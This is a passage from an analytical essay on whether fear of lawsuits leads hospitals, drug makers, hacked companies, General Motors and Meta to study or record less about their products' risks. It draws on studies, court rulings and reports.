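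The Michigan study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across the state in its later years. The university also insured itself and employed its own doctors, so it could settle a case without persuading an outside insurer or a surgeon with his own lawyer. Kachalia, Sands and colleagues (2018) later compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted similar programmes with others that hadn't. Claims and legal costs improved at some of the four, and liability didn't get worse at any. The Michigan results may therefore overstate the benefit a typical hospital could expect, but the fear that openness would greatly increase claims looks mistaken.

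I wouldn't extend this to manufacturers without more evidence. A hospital that tells a patient it misread her scan doesn't give other patients grounds to sue, whereas Bayer's recall of Baycol alerted everyone who had taken the drug. Michigan's patients also already knew that something had gone badly, and some would have sued just to find out what had happened. By contrast, a customer who has never connected her cough with her flooring isn't planning to sue, so an apology wouldn't prevent a lawsuit.

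If lawsuits strongly helped or hindered hospitals in learning from their mistakes, the effect should eventually show up in patients' health. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and found that most detected no association between liability risk and quality of care. Of 20 studies of deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no association and five found limited evidence of one.

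These results suggest that liability has no large effect in either direction. Heavier liability didn't reliably make hospitals more dangerous, or safer, as people who think lawsuits prompt investigation would hope. Two opposing effects could also have cancelled out, as they did for carcinogens in states that adopted both audit privilege and immunity. And most doctors have insurance that pays the whole claim, with similar premiums for careful and careless doctors in the same specialty, so changes in the law may have little effect on individual doctors.

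### Trials that leave out pregnant women

The exclusion of pregnant women from most drug trials may be the most widely accepted example of fear of lawsuits stopping research. A speaker at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Inclusion of Pregnant and Lactating Persons in Clinical Trials* (2023) said that liability is "the single most common reason" decision makers give for it. At least 69% of the late-stage trials that the US government was funding and recruiting for in 2022 excluded pregnant women. Yet 70% of pregnant women take at least one prescription medicine, often without knowing whether it is safe for the baby.

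Congress asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to examine the real and perceived risk of liability. Their committee commissioned the law firm Hogan Lovells to search for cases. Its report, *Advancing Clinical Research with Pregnant and Lactating Populations* (2024), says the firm found no published case since 1962, when the modern rules on drug trials began, in which anyone sued over an injury from a pregnant woman's participation in a trial. The firm did find more than 1,000 filed cases over drugs already on the market, involving 36 products, not counting DES.

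The lawsuits that the lawyers found came from the use of drugs after approval. They found none from the trials that companies were said to be afraid to run. The committee concluded that evidence of legal risk does not explain why pregnant women are kept out of trials.

The absence of lawsuits is weaker evidence than it looks, because trials seldom include pregnant women. About 3% of all babies have a serious birth anomaly, whatever their mothers took. If 10,000 pregnant women had taken part in trials since 1962, about 300 of their babies would have had one, and a complete absence of lawsuits would be remarkable. With only 200 women, the number would have been about six, and the absence would mean very little. The National Academies couldn't find out how many pregnant women had taken part. Colton, Katz and colleagues (2024), who carried out the search for lawsuits, also warn in *Scope of Liability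 Related to Pharmaceuticals Dispensed to Pregnant and Lactating Women* that it could have missed private settlements.

Breastfeeding women provide a better test because their participation in most trials of new drugs creates no more legal risk than anyone else's. They have to stop breastfeeding to take part, so the drug never reaches the baby. The search also found no lawsuits over such trials. Yet half of the government-funded trials excluded breastfeeding women, so sponsors evidently leave women out for reasons other than a real risk of being sued.

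The committee also notes that European trials routinely exclude pregnant women, even though the law there requires trials to carry insurance for injured participants and punitive damages are rarer. This is only limited evidence that liability doesn't drive the exclusion, since many drug companies sell in both markets and may design a single trial to satisfy their American lawyers.

### Fear without lawsuits

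Decision makers may cancel a trial because they wrongly believe it would expose them to lawsuits. The National Academies' *Factors That Dissuade Sponsors and Investigators from Including Pregnant and Lactating Women* suggests that perceptions of liability may have more influence than actual liability.

The committee gives several explanations for the misperception. Most people in the field know about thalidomide, a sedative that caused malformations in more than 10,000 babies. The company that hoped to sell it in the United States gave samples to more than 20,000 people, about 600 of them pregnant, in a marketing effort it described as studies. Lawyers who remember the lawsuits that followed may not remember that nobody monitored the patients or asked for their consent. The ethics boards that approve trials also tend to give more weight to how severe an injury could be than to how likely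 it is. Colton and colleagues note that company lawyers have few examples to learn from because few sponsors have included pregnant women. Cancelling trials out of fear of liability therefore helps sustain that fear.

The best remedy depends on whether companies' fear of liability is justified. If they overestimate the risk, cutting damages may change nothing, because they weren't responding to actual damages. Publishing the record of past trials might do more. Insurance could help in either case, and the committee suggests letting researchers use federal grants to buy policies that compensate injured participants without a lawsuit.

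Some sponsors may cite liability because it sounds better than their other reasons. The National Academies list several, including the cost and complexity of the trials, difficulty recruiting participants, risk to the company's reputation and lack of a financial reward. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't require a company to test a drug on pregnant women before selling it to adults in general. A company that can sell the drug to pregnant women anyway has little reason to pay for the trial, even if it couldn't be sued.

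### The lawsuits a trial might help

The committee's figure of zero covers only lawsuits by trial participants over their own injuries. A trial could also find a danger, and thousands of women who had taken the drug after its approval might then use the results in lawsuits, as the rider used the scooter memo. Wagner's theory of strategic ignorance is about this second possibility.

For marketed drugs, the evidence suggests more strongly that companies can gain from ignorance. Colton and colleagues report that manufacturers often get cases about these drugs dismissed before trial. One successful argument is that federal law didn't allow the company to add the warning the plaintiff wanted because there wasn't enough evidence of the danger. Plaintiffs do better when new evidence shows that the company knew or should have known of an increased risk. The National Academies add that a company might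 argue that it didn't know of the danger and had no duty to investigate it because the FDA didn't require the test. Plaintiffs have tried to counter this argument by suing over the failure to test, as with the antidepressant Paxil and the anti-nausea drug Zofran.

A trial can also produce a false alarm. If it includes only a few hundred pregnant women, the group that took the drug may have more anomalies by chance alone, and a plaintiff's lawyer could use those figures in a lawsuit.

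But good results can also protect a company, and they are worth more here than in the sealant example. Because 3% of babies have serious anomalies anyway, a popular drug will attract lawsuits even if it is harmless. If 100,000 pregnant women take it each year, about 3,000 will have a baby with an anomaly, and many will wonder whether the drug caused it. The cost of such lawsuits led Bendectin's maker to withdraw the drug. A large trial with a comparison group, run before the drug went on sale, would have given the company a strong answer to these lawsuits from the start.

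The committee argues that leaving pregnant women out of trials appears to increase overall legal risk, because a dangerous drug can then injure far more of them once it is on sale. Exclusion probably does increase injuries, but it is less clear that it increases what manufacturers pay, because they often win these cases and, as the committee itself says, have generally managed the risk through labels and monitoring after approval. The committee has much stronger evidence about lawsuits by trial participants than about whether exclusion increases overall legal risk.

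The law may also be changing. The Supreme Court's 2022 decision in Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization let states ban abortion. The committee expected the decision to increase the liability risk of including pregnant women in research, as states pass new laws to protect fetal life. A sponsor can't learn much about that added risk from a search of cases going back to 1962.

The committee's first recommendation was that the FDA state clearly that it expects companies to study drugs in the pregnant women who are likely to use them. If a participant sued, a company that had followed this guidance would have some evidence that it took reasonable care. The guidance would also make it harder for a company that had not done such studies to argue in court that it had no duty to do them.

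## Separate studying less from writing less

Doctors can keep meeting to review deaths but say less about them, and a count of meetings wouldn't show the change. Companies are also tempted to say less after a cyberattack, because customers whose data was stolen may sue. In *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023) asked people who handle these attacks how the fear of lawsuits affects their work. They found that companies still investigate, but lawyers often stop anyone from writing down the results.

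### Investigations without reports

Between 2020 and 2022 they held 69 interviews, each lasting 30 to 60 minutes, with lawyers, insurers, regulators and forensic investigators, who work out how hackers got in. Their sample covered much of the US market, including lawyers from 70% of the law firms that work with more than two major cyber insurers. They took notes instead of recording, because recording made early interviewees uncomfortable, and later sent everyone a summary to check.

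Interviews like these can't establish how common a practice is, as Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge. Forensic firms also sell reports and recommendations, so they have a reason to complain about lawyers who don't want them, but the lawyers described the same practices.

A company that suspects a breach often calls a lawyer first. The emergency number on many cyber insurance policies goes straight to a law firm. The law firm then hires forensic investigators, usually through a three-way contract with the company, so that it can argue they are helping it give legal advice or prepare for a lawsuit. If a court agrees, the investigators' work stays out of discovery.

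This arrangement failed Capital One, a bank that lost the personal data of 100 million customers in 2019. Its lawyers hired the forensic firm Mandiant, which wrote a report on how the bank's defences had failed and what to fix. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to the customers who were suing. The court decided that the report was not protected because the bank would have wanted much the same one even without a lawsuit. One reason was that the bank already had a contract with Mandiant before the breach. Another was that it had given the report to technical staff and managers who could use it.

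Many lawyers responded by avoiding reports altogether. None of the 23 lawyers in the study always encouraged a written report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. About 75% of one lawyer's cases produced a report before the Capital One ruling, and at most about 25% did afterwards. An investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases.

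When lawyers do allow a report, they edit it. One lawyer told investigators to use "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator spent two or three days arguing with lawyers over whether a report could call a server vulnerable. Several lawyers also keep out recommendations, because if investigators suggest nine improvements and the company makes three, the victims of the next attack can point to the other six.

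Several lawyers said they were least likely to want a report when the company's security had been very poor, so companies with the most to learn are less likely to get written findings.

### What the engineers miss

Lawyers also limit who hears the findings. Employees who know the network best may join a call to answer a question but have to leave before the main discussion. Some lawyers pass on the findings themselves, and investigators complained that these lawyers garbled or left out technical details. One investigator pointed out that it is impractical to read 7,000 internet addresses aloud to a client who needs to block them. Without a written recommendation from an outside expert, an IT director finds it harder to persuade senior managers to pay for a fix.

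Many lawyers thought that spoken advice was enough, though several disagreed.

A company that sets out only to write less can end up studying less, because some of its precautions weaken the investigation. Hiring an unfamiliar forensic firm strengthens the claim to secrecy, but the newcomers have to learn the network while the hackers may still be inside it. Sending every question through a lawyer takes time, and evidence can disappear in the meantime. Investigators who depend on a few law firms for business hesitate to suggest tests that the lawyers haven't requested.

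Courts rarely let companies keep pre-breach security tests secret, so if fear of discovery stopped companies from investigating, we would expect to see it in this kind of testing. Yet most of the people interviewed thought this danger was more theoretical than real, because preventing an attack was worth far more than avoiding the small risk that a test would later hurt the company in court. Lawyers did soften the results, however. One lawyer who received an assessment full of red warnings told the testers to leave it as a draft.

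This is some evidence against a large chilling effect on routine testing, although people who work on security tests may rarely meet the companies that decide against them. Cybersecurity is also a field where theory predicts companies will test, because a company bears much of the cost of an attack itself, in lost business and repairs, even if nobody sues. A chemical maker, by contrast, bears none of the cost of a customer's cancer unless the customer can prove her case.

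The lawyers' caution may be out of proportion to the threat. Most breaches don't lead to a lawsuit, and the lawsuits that follow seldom succeed. Schwarcz and colleagues also mention the more cynical explanation that the emphasis on secrecy keeps lawyers in charge.

Privilege seemed to help with environmental audits, but it harms breach investigations because a company can get it only by putting lawyers in control and keeping the findings from its own staff. Schwarcz and colleagues propose protecting a company's response to a breach no matter who runs it or reads the results. In exchange, the company would have to disclose specific forensic evidence so that victims could still hold it to account. The protection wouldn't cover testing before a breach, where the researchers found little sign that companies needed it.

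### Insurers who can't see what went wrong

Insurers pay for many of these investigations but almost never receive anything in writing. After heavy ransomware losses in 2020, one underwriter rebuilt the company's pricing model from personal understanding, "not from real data".

Companies that insure AI agents could have the same problem. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. Old claims are a poor guide to new systems, because the length of the tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. An insurer therefore needs to learn as much as possible from each failure. A developer that expects a lawsuit would have the same reasons as a hacked bank to resist producing a report, so insurers would probably have to insist. Schwarcz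 and colleagues heard of one foreign insurer that obtained the report on a cyber incident by refusing to pay the claim until it saw it.

### General Motors and the word "defect"

In February 2014 General Motors began recalling cars whose ignition switch could slip out of the "run" position while the car was being driven. The car then lost power, and its airbags might not inflate in a crash. The recall grew to about 2.2 million vehicles in the United States, and GM linked the switch to at least 13 deaths. GM's engineers had known since production began that the key turned too easily.

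GM hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the recall had taken more than a decade. Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect* quotes a passage of his report in which some employees said they took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers didn't want any. Valukas's team found no order banning notes.

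GM gave its engineers explicit advice about wording. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014), a settlement between GM and the US car-safety regulator, reproduces slides from a training session in January 2008. They include a long list of "judgment words" to avoid, which is probably the list that Viscusi describes. Engineers don't need some of these words, such as "rolling sarcophagus", but the list also contains "defect", "safety" and "problem". GM suggested "issue", "condition" or "matter" as milder terms, and "does not perform to design" in place of "defective".

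Friedman (2014), the regulator's acting head, said in *GM Consent Order Press Conference* that such words are essential for engineers who need to warn their superiors. GM admitted that it had reported the defect late and paid $35 million, the most the law allowed. It also agreed to disavow some of the advice in its training.

But in the same slides, GM told its engineers both to describe test results more cautiously and to test more, which is evidence that a company can restrict wording without cutting research. Much of the session was about recalls that GM blamed on inadequate testing. In one case, the lining of a car's roof might not have cushioned a passenger's head well enough. Engineers had tested only the condition they judged to be the worst case, and GM now wanted them to assess each new model at a range of angles, in ten-degree steps.

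The rules about wording didn't stop engineers from describing the ignition defect clearly, either. Friedman quoted a September 2012 email in which a GM engineer explained, in two sentences and without any of the forbidden words, that a driver's knee could turn off the ignition and that the airbags would then not deploy. GM took another 17 months to report the defect.

### Lawyers or disorganisation

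In *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, Valukas (2014) told the Senate that a series of individual and organisational failures caused the delay. Engineers didn't consider stalling a safety problem, so committees debated whether a repair was worth its cost. Those who investigated the stalls in 2004 and 2005 didn't realise that turning the key also disabled the airbags.

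The most damaging gap in GM's records was an unchanged part number. In 2006 the engineer who had approved the faulty switch authorised a stronger one but kept the old number. Because the switch appeared to be the same, later investigators couldn't understand why newer cars had such different accident records. In 2013 an expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer took the switches apart and found the change.

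In his report, Valukas blamed ignorance and bureaucratic delay and found no deliberate cover-up, according to The Vindicator's *Valukas' GM faulty ignition switch report released*. The threat of liability doesn't seem to have sped up GM's investigation much. GM's outside lawyers warned by 2011 that the company might have to pay punitive damages, but the investigation still languished. Valukas's most serious charge against GM's own lawyers was that they failed to notice and report a trend in the lawsuits. ACC Docket, a magazine for in-house lawyers, questioned whether that charge was fair.

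Valukas had ties to GM, as he was chairman of Jenner & Block, one of its outside law firms (Insurance Journal, 2014). Missing notes also make it harder for any investigator to tell whether fear of lawsuits influenced a decision, and Valukas couldn't even establish who had made the decisions. Fear of lawsuits may have added to the delay, but the evidence for disorganisation is much stronger.

### When careful wording helps

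Advice like GM's is common. Lawyers tell employees to stick to facts, avoid jokes and speculation, and imagine each email printed in a newspaper. Lawyers who run internal investigations often report their conclusions orally.

The usual defence of writing less is that careless words can mislead a jury. Early guesses are often wrong. After one cyberattack, the chief executive learned that hackers had taken over the IT director's computer and immediately concluded that they had got in through it. Timestamps later proved that the attack had begun earlier. If a report had included that first theory, a plaintiff's lawyer could have quoted it for years.

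Precise writing is also more useful to engineers. GM reviewed ten weeks of safety comments from employees who drove company cars, and considered 34% of them inappropriately worded. One comment, "Unbelievable Engineering screw up", described no specific problem to investigate. Another driver reported that the wipers ran for three or four seconds and then stopped for seven or eight minutes, a fault that an engineer could try to reproduce.

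However, GM also listed as unhelpful a comment from a driver who believed that the wheels were too soft and weak and could cause a serious problem. That was speculation, but an engineer could use it to decide which part to inspect. A reasonable test of such advice is whether the new wording is at least as informative as the old. By that test, "broke and separated 10mm", another of GM's suggestions, is an improvement on "flawed", but "issue" is worse than "safety problem" because a busy manager may not realise that anyone could get hurt.

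Careful wording does little to protect a company from a damaging fact. The scooter memo gives the number of snapped cables without any loose language, and it would still be devastating in court. A company that wants to avoid that kind of evidence has to discourage people from recording results or from running the test.

Advice about wording can also hide a real chilling effect. One of GM's examples of what not to write was a 1999 memo by a senior safety manager at DaimlerChrysler. The regulator wanted a survey to find out why some vehicles were slipping from park into reverse, and the manager warned that it might give "product liability credence to a hypothesis we have long ignored". A plaintiff's lawyers later used the memo at a trial. The memo is rare written evidence of a manager treating liability as a reason not to study a danger, though it doesn't establish that the company refused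 to do the survey. A manager who had taken GM's advice could have reasoned the same way and left no record of it. The same problem arises with lawyers' advice to Meta's researchers.

Tobacco companies' lawyers were reviewing old research decades ago. *Pure Smoke* (Givelber 2005) cites an October 1987 interim report on significant documents found in a review of R.J. Reynolds's files. One appendix contains the company's answer in a lawsuit, in which it said science had not established that smoking causes disease, so the reviewers were presumably checking the files against what the company had told courts. Such a review deals with existing research, but there is separate evidence that tobacco companies also did less research. A senior scientist at Philip Morris wrote that the industry had not let its experts contribute to research on smoking and health "because of the liability suit situation".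 Givelber notes that companies also had a commercial motive for avoiding such research, because smokers might have taken a search for a safer cigarette as a sign that ordinary ones were dangerous.

### Count the cables

An outsider who finds fewer reports should look for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of words, such as laboratory invoices, machine logs and purchases of test parts. Suppose the scooter company wrote 20 safety memos last year, each about a test of 300 cables, and only five this year. It is probably testing as much and writing less if it still bought 6,000 cables for testing, but testing less if it bought only 1,500.

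Budget data need more careful interpretation. After the Capital One ruling, one lawyer began advising clients to pay forensic firms from the legal budget instead of the IT budget. Someone who tracked only IT spending would mistake this shift for a drop in investigation.

The outsider also needs to know whether the product changed, because a test that nobody hears about prevents no injuries.

| What the company is doing | Tests | Written reports | Repairs |
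|---|---|---|---|
| Studying less | Fall | Fall | Fall |
| Writing less, but telling its engineers the results | Steady | Fall | Steady |
| Writing less, and keeping the results from its engineers | Steady | Fall | Fall |

Counting only reports would not distinguish the three cases. Counting only repairs would also be misleading, because repairs also fall when a company tests as much as ever but doesn't pass on the results. The remedies differ too, since paying for more tests would do little to help a hacked company whose lawyers exclude the engineers from discussions.

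## Find the cause when a technology firm cuts its research

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the best-documented case of a firm cutting, narrowing or closing research into harm from its own products. A leak and thousands of lawsuits have exposed emails and chats in which its executives and researchers discuss what to study. They gave several reasons for studying less, which changed over time.

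### A study that ended in 2020

In 2020 Meta's scientists worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, a study of what happens when people give up Facebook. Those who stopped using it for a week reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with other people. Meta then ended the work.

Meta and the American school districts suing it disagree about why the company stopped the research. Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried 'Causal' Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) describes a court filing for the districts. According to the filing, Meta dismissed the study's results as tainted by the "existing media narrative" about the company and did no more research, although one of its researchers insisted that the study had found a causal effect. Meta says it stopped because the study's method was flawed.

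Meta's objection is reasonable. People who give up Facebook know that they have, and those who have read that it makes people unhappy may report feeling better for that reason alone. But a company that wanted the answer could have run a better study, perhaps by asking a second group to give up a different app. The plaintiffs say that Meta instead stopped altogether, which would suggest that it didn't want the answer or didn't think it was worth the money. However, the plaintiffs chose which documents to quote, and the documents themselves weren't public when they filed.

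Project Mercury is weak evidence that liability deters companies from researching their products' risks. None of the remarks Insurance Journal quotes mentions a lawsuit. One employee compared Meta to tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were harmful and kept quiet, but the employee was arguing against hiding the results.

### The day after the leak

On 14 September 2021, The Wall Street Journal published a story based on documents that the whistleblower Frances Haugen had leaked. In one of Meta's own studies, 32% of teenage girls had said that when they already disliked how they looked, Instagram made them unhappier.

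The next day Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, emailed senior colleagues that he was considering whether to "change our approach to research and analytics around social issues". A court unsealed the email in 2026. Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues*, a repost of a Verge article, quotes it at length.

Zuckerberg complained about publicity. He wrote that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff" and that this had "worked surprisingly well for them". Meta reported more child abuse images than its rivals, and he thought this made it look as if Meta had more of them. He felt that the company deserved praise for its research, but that journalists would use any study to accuse it of doing too little.

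His colleagues mostly wanted to continue the research. Javier Olivan, then a vice-president, called it "the responsible thing to do" but suggested limiting it to issues where Meta already saw a clear correlation with the use of its products. That would have seriously restricted the research, because researchers usually have to study an issue before they can find a correlation. Another executive, Guy Rosen, set out options ranging from centralising the most sensitive teams, which would let Meta control who could read their work, to disbanding them and hiring outsiders when needed. The executives recommended centralising the teams, and Meta announced the change before the head of Instagram testified to the Senate that December.

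Meta restricted access to the research more than it reduced the research itself, which is what one would expect if leaks were the cause. The Meta analyst who told a Tennessee jury that user research should stay internal gave the leak as his reason. Platformer's *Meta settles with the states over child safety failures* goes further, reporting that Meta "dramatically curtailed internal research" after the leak, but gives no figures.

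The published parts of the emails don't mention lawsuits, but an executive worried about lawsuits has good reason not to write that down. Zuckerberg put "privileged and confidential" in the subject line. He may have had legal risk in mind, or he may have just been labelling a sensitive email.

### Four conversations between researchers

On 6 October 2022, federal courts combined lawsuits over social media's effects on young people into one proceeding in California. In four documents that bear directly on liability, Meta's researchers tell each other what the company's lawyers have advised. The first dates from five weeks after the courts combined the cases, and the last from July 2023.

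Meta gave the documents to the District of Columbia, which was suing it separately, and then demanded them back, claiming they were privileged. In October 2025 Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia refused to let Meta reclaim them. Her *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege* summarises all four documents.

In the first two, researchers said that lawyers wanted them to remove passages showing that Meta knew how vulnerable teenagers were at their stage of development, because government investigators might use the passages. The third was about lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on teenagers' mental health because of the risk from lawsuits. The fourth concerned a presentation intended for executives about harmful content that teenagers had seen on Meta's platforms. Judge Williams wrote that lawyers had explicitly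 advised researchers to "remove," "block" and "limit" their research.

Only the third document is evidence that liability led Meta to do less research. The first two, like General Motors' list of forbidden words, are about putting less in writing. The fourth is about what to tell the people who could have changed the product.

Judge Williams relied on the crime-fraud exception, under which a company loses privilege if it uses a lawyer's advice to further a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. The exception requires only probable cause, and she said she wasn't deciding whether Meta had done anything wrong. She rejected the District's other main argument, that Meta had given up its privilege by publicly denying that it buried research.

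Meta told Bloomberg Law that these were "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions" and that nobody had deleted or destroyed any findings (*Meta Loses Bid to Block Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*, 2025). Even if that is true, liability could still chill research, because a lawyer might talk a team out of a study before there are any findings to destroy.

### What became of the study

In January 2026, two California judges reached the opposite conclusion about the same documents. *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged* (Berman, 2026) goes through the federal ruling document by document and gives the best account of what Meta did after getting the advice.

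Three of the documents concern a study called MYST. In the first two, researchers discussed changing the wording of the study's proposal but left it as it was. In the third, they discussed redesigning the study with lawyers. In the fourth document, lawyers suggested edits to a set of slides, and the slides changed. Meta had kept the earlier versions of everything and had already given the plaintiffs seven versions of the study. The judge therefore found that Meta hadn't destroyed evidence, and let it keep the researchers' messages private as long as it handed over the older versions.

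MYST seems to have gone ahead in some form, and the advice in the first two documents had little effect on it. Its older versions should be more useful than the lawyers' advice for measuring a chilling effect. If the first draft included questions for teenagers about self-harm, the last one didn't, and nobody at Meta asked them elsewhere, then Meta studied less. If the questions stayed in and only the introduction changed, Meta wrote less without studying less.

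In May the federal court rejected another attempt to obtain Meta employees' communications with lawyers about a slide deck, but ordered the company to produce the original slides, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

In the second January ruling, a state court judge in Los Angeles held that privilege covers a lawyer's advice about the direction of future research, how to describe it and whether to publish it, as long as the company doesn't destroy evidence or conceal it in litigation. Plaintiffs may tell jurors that Meta changed the direction of a study, but may not reveal legal advice that led to the change.

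A rule like that makes it hard to establish why a company cut its research. Emails about bad press can come out in discovery, while messages about legal risk usually stay private. Anyone who relies on what has become public will therefore tend to underestimate how often liability was the reason. The plaintiffs' choices push the other way, because they look for the most damaging pages in an enormous file. (The serial number on one of the four documents is above 1.39 million.)

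The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice make the main business argument against Judge Williams's ruling in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). The Chamber represents companies in every industry, and NetChoice is a trade group for online businesses. They argue that lawyers routinely warn employees about careless wording, and that exposing this advice will make companies hesitate to ask for it or censor themselves instead. They also complain that Judge Williams refused to consider Meta's evidence that its lawyers had never told the researchers involved to delete or change results.

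This is another prediction of a chilling effect, on conversations with lawyers, and the brief offers no data for it. The prediction is also awkward for the companies, because if advice like this is routine, then Meta's researchers weren't unusual, and fear of lawsuits shapes what employees write about risk in many other firms. But the brief's examples are mostly about wording, and it doesn't say that lawyers routinely stop studies.

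Meta asked the District's highest court to overturn the ruling, and the court refused in July 2026. MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026) quotes the judges as saying they could step in only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" the conclusion that Meta had used legal advice to further a fraud. Because that standard is very hard to meet, the refusal doesn't mean the judges thought Judge Williams was right.

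### Questions nobody could ask teenagers

The most direct claims that Meta did less research come from people who worked on its virtual-reality products. Six whistleblowers went public in September 2025, and ten senators from both parties set out these claims in a letter to Zuckerberg, published by Senator Blackburn's office (2025).

According to the letter, research on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and bullying had to go through an extra review called the Social Issues Protocol. The whistleblowers said legal staff altered or shut down work on teenagers' safety and required data to be destroyed. Researchers couldn't ask teenagers survey questions that might lead them to talk about dieting or body image, and Meta turned down proposals to study those subjects directly. One whistleblower said a "variety of topics" went unresearched, including bullying and grooming in virtual reality.

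If these claims are true, Meta was studying less, but the threat came more from regulators than from injured customers. Legal staff reportedly cited "regulatory concerns", the company's reputation, and a wish to avoid actual knowledge that children were using the product. US law requires companies to get a parent's permission before collecting data from children under 13. For a service aimed at the general public, this duty applies only when the company actually knows that a user is that young. A company under such a rule has the same reason not to look as the sealant company had when it paid only for dangers it knew about.

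Ignorance of this kind is hard to maintain in a large company. State attorneys general alleged in their own lawsuit that Meta's researchers took pains to avoid discovering Instagram users under 13 in their studies, and that Zuckerberg had seen an internal report on four million such users. If both allegations are true, the researchers' caution did little to keep Meta ignorant, because other employees were counting these users.

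The senators' letter gives one side's account, although it cites sworn declarations and internal documents. In a general statement to The Verge, Meta said it remains committed to "transparent, industry-leading research" and uses the results to improve its products.

Judges may allow more of this evidence to become public. In August 2026, during a trial brought by four states, Meta tried to stop a former virtual-reality researcher, Jason Sattizahn, from testifying that its lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026) reports that federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block his testimony entirely. She said that a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice and so aren't privileged. She doubted, though, that research on virtual reality was relevant to a case about Facebook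 and Instagram, and the case settled five days later.

### Put the causes in order

Sorting the record by date helps to separate the possible causes.

| When | What happened to the research | Reasons on record | Main weakness of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Meta ended Project Mercury | Flawed method, says Meta; unwelcome results, say plaintiffs | Plaintiffs chose the quotations |
| Late 2021 | Meta centralised sensitive research teams | Leaks and bad press | Executives may have left legal motives out of emails |
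| November 2022 to July 2023 | Lawyers advised cutting passages, redesigning a study and changing slides | Lawsuits and government investigations | Researchers were retelling the advice, and didn't follow all of it |
| Alleged in 2025 | Legal staff turned down studies of teenagers in virtual reality | Regulators and reputation | The account comes from whistleblowers |

The 2021 reorganisation came about a year before the federal proceeding began, and its planners were worried about leaks. The legal advice came after the lawsuits, and researchers said the lawsuits prompted it. In both periods the timing fits the stated motive, and timing and motive together are stronger evidence than either alone. They support the view that bad press caused the first retreat and that liability then affected some of the remaining research.

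The two causes are hard to separate, however. Potential plaintiffs learned from Haugen's documents what Meta had found, which probably encouraged some of them to sue. In 2021, an executive who wanted to prevent another leak could have been worried about bad publicity, lawsuits or both.

Comparing topics can help identify the cause. In July 2023, the month of the last of the four documents, Meta announced studies of its effects on democracy in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023). It had worked on them with outside academics and had no power to restrict their findings. Hardly anyone can sue over a polarised electorate, whereas a teenager can sue over an eating disorder. Meta's openness about its effects on democracy, while lawyers edited its research on harm to teenagers, looks more like fear of lawsuits than a general loss of interest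 in research.

This comparison is suggestive at best. Meta had agreed to the democracy studies before Haugen's leak, and pulling out would have been embarrassing. The academics also cite another legal cause: privacy obligations had led social media companies to restrict data that outsiders could previously study. And Meta laid off thousands of employees in the winter of 2022–23, so any drop in studies around then could reflect cost-cutting.

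Liability also seems to have kept one team at Meta going. George Volichenko, a data scientist, worked on Instagram's well-being team for teenagers from 2022 to 2023. Only 0.165% of teenagers had switched on one of its safety features, a reminder to take a break. He testified that when he raised the low use of the team's features, his manager told him not to worry, because the team existed partly to protect Meta against upcoming lawsuits. If the manager meant it, the threat of lawsuits led Meta to fund safety work that would look good in court, whether or not anyone used the result, in the same months that it led lawyers to edit research.

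In theory, liability should discourage Meta from researching the risks of its products, because Meta resembles the sealant company in the case where testing cost it most. Depression has many causes, and Meta has an enormous number of past users who could use a bad result in a lawsuit.

### What jurors did with the research

Juries found against Meta in New Mexico on 24 March 2026 and in Los Angeles the next day (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). Meta's own research was part of the evidence. Jurors in New Mexico watched a deposition in which lawyers asked Zuckerberg what the company had learned from its studies of young users and how it had responded (Lee, 2026). He played down many of the findings (Engadget, *Mark Zuckerberg downplays Meta's own research in New Mexico child safety trial*).

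Other companies could conclude from this either that research is dangerous, as a cautious lawyer might, or that they should act promptly on what they find. New Mexico's lawyers also asked what Meta had done about the findings, and the same question hurt Ford's defense in the Pinto case. Meta would have been in a better position if it had done the same research and could show that it had made changes promptly.

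The Los Angeles verdict also suggests that a company gets limited protection from not researching its products' risks. In his 2021 email, Zuckerberg wrote that YouTube "seems to intentionally bury its head in the sand", but the jury held YouTube's owner, Google, liable alongside Meta. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the $6 million award survived a challenge in the trial court. Meta has appealed.

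Later cases add little evidence about research. In October 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, but that verdict was about privacy (Global News, *Meta ordered to pay US$25B after jury says it misled consumers*, 2026). The same month, Meta settled with a teenage plaintiff during another trial.

The settlement with the states could matter much more. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion to 47 states, the District of Columbia and US territories, without admitting wrongdoing. Meta will also help set up an independent foundation to study how social media affects teenagers, and will give it data from users who consent. An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years, according to Bracy's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement*. The deal still needed a court's approval when it was announced.

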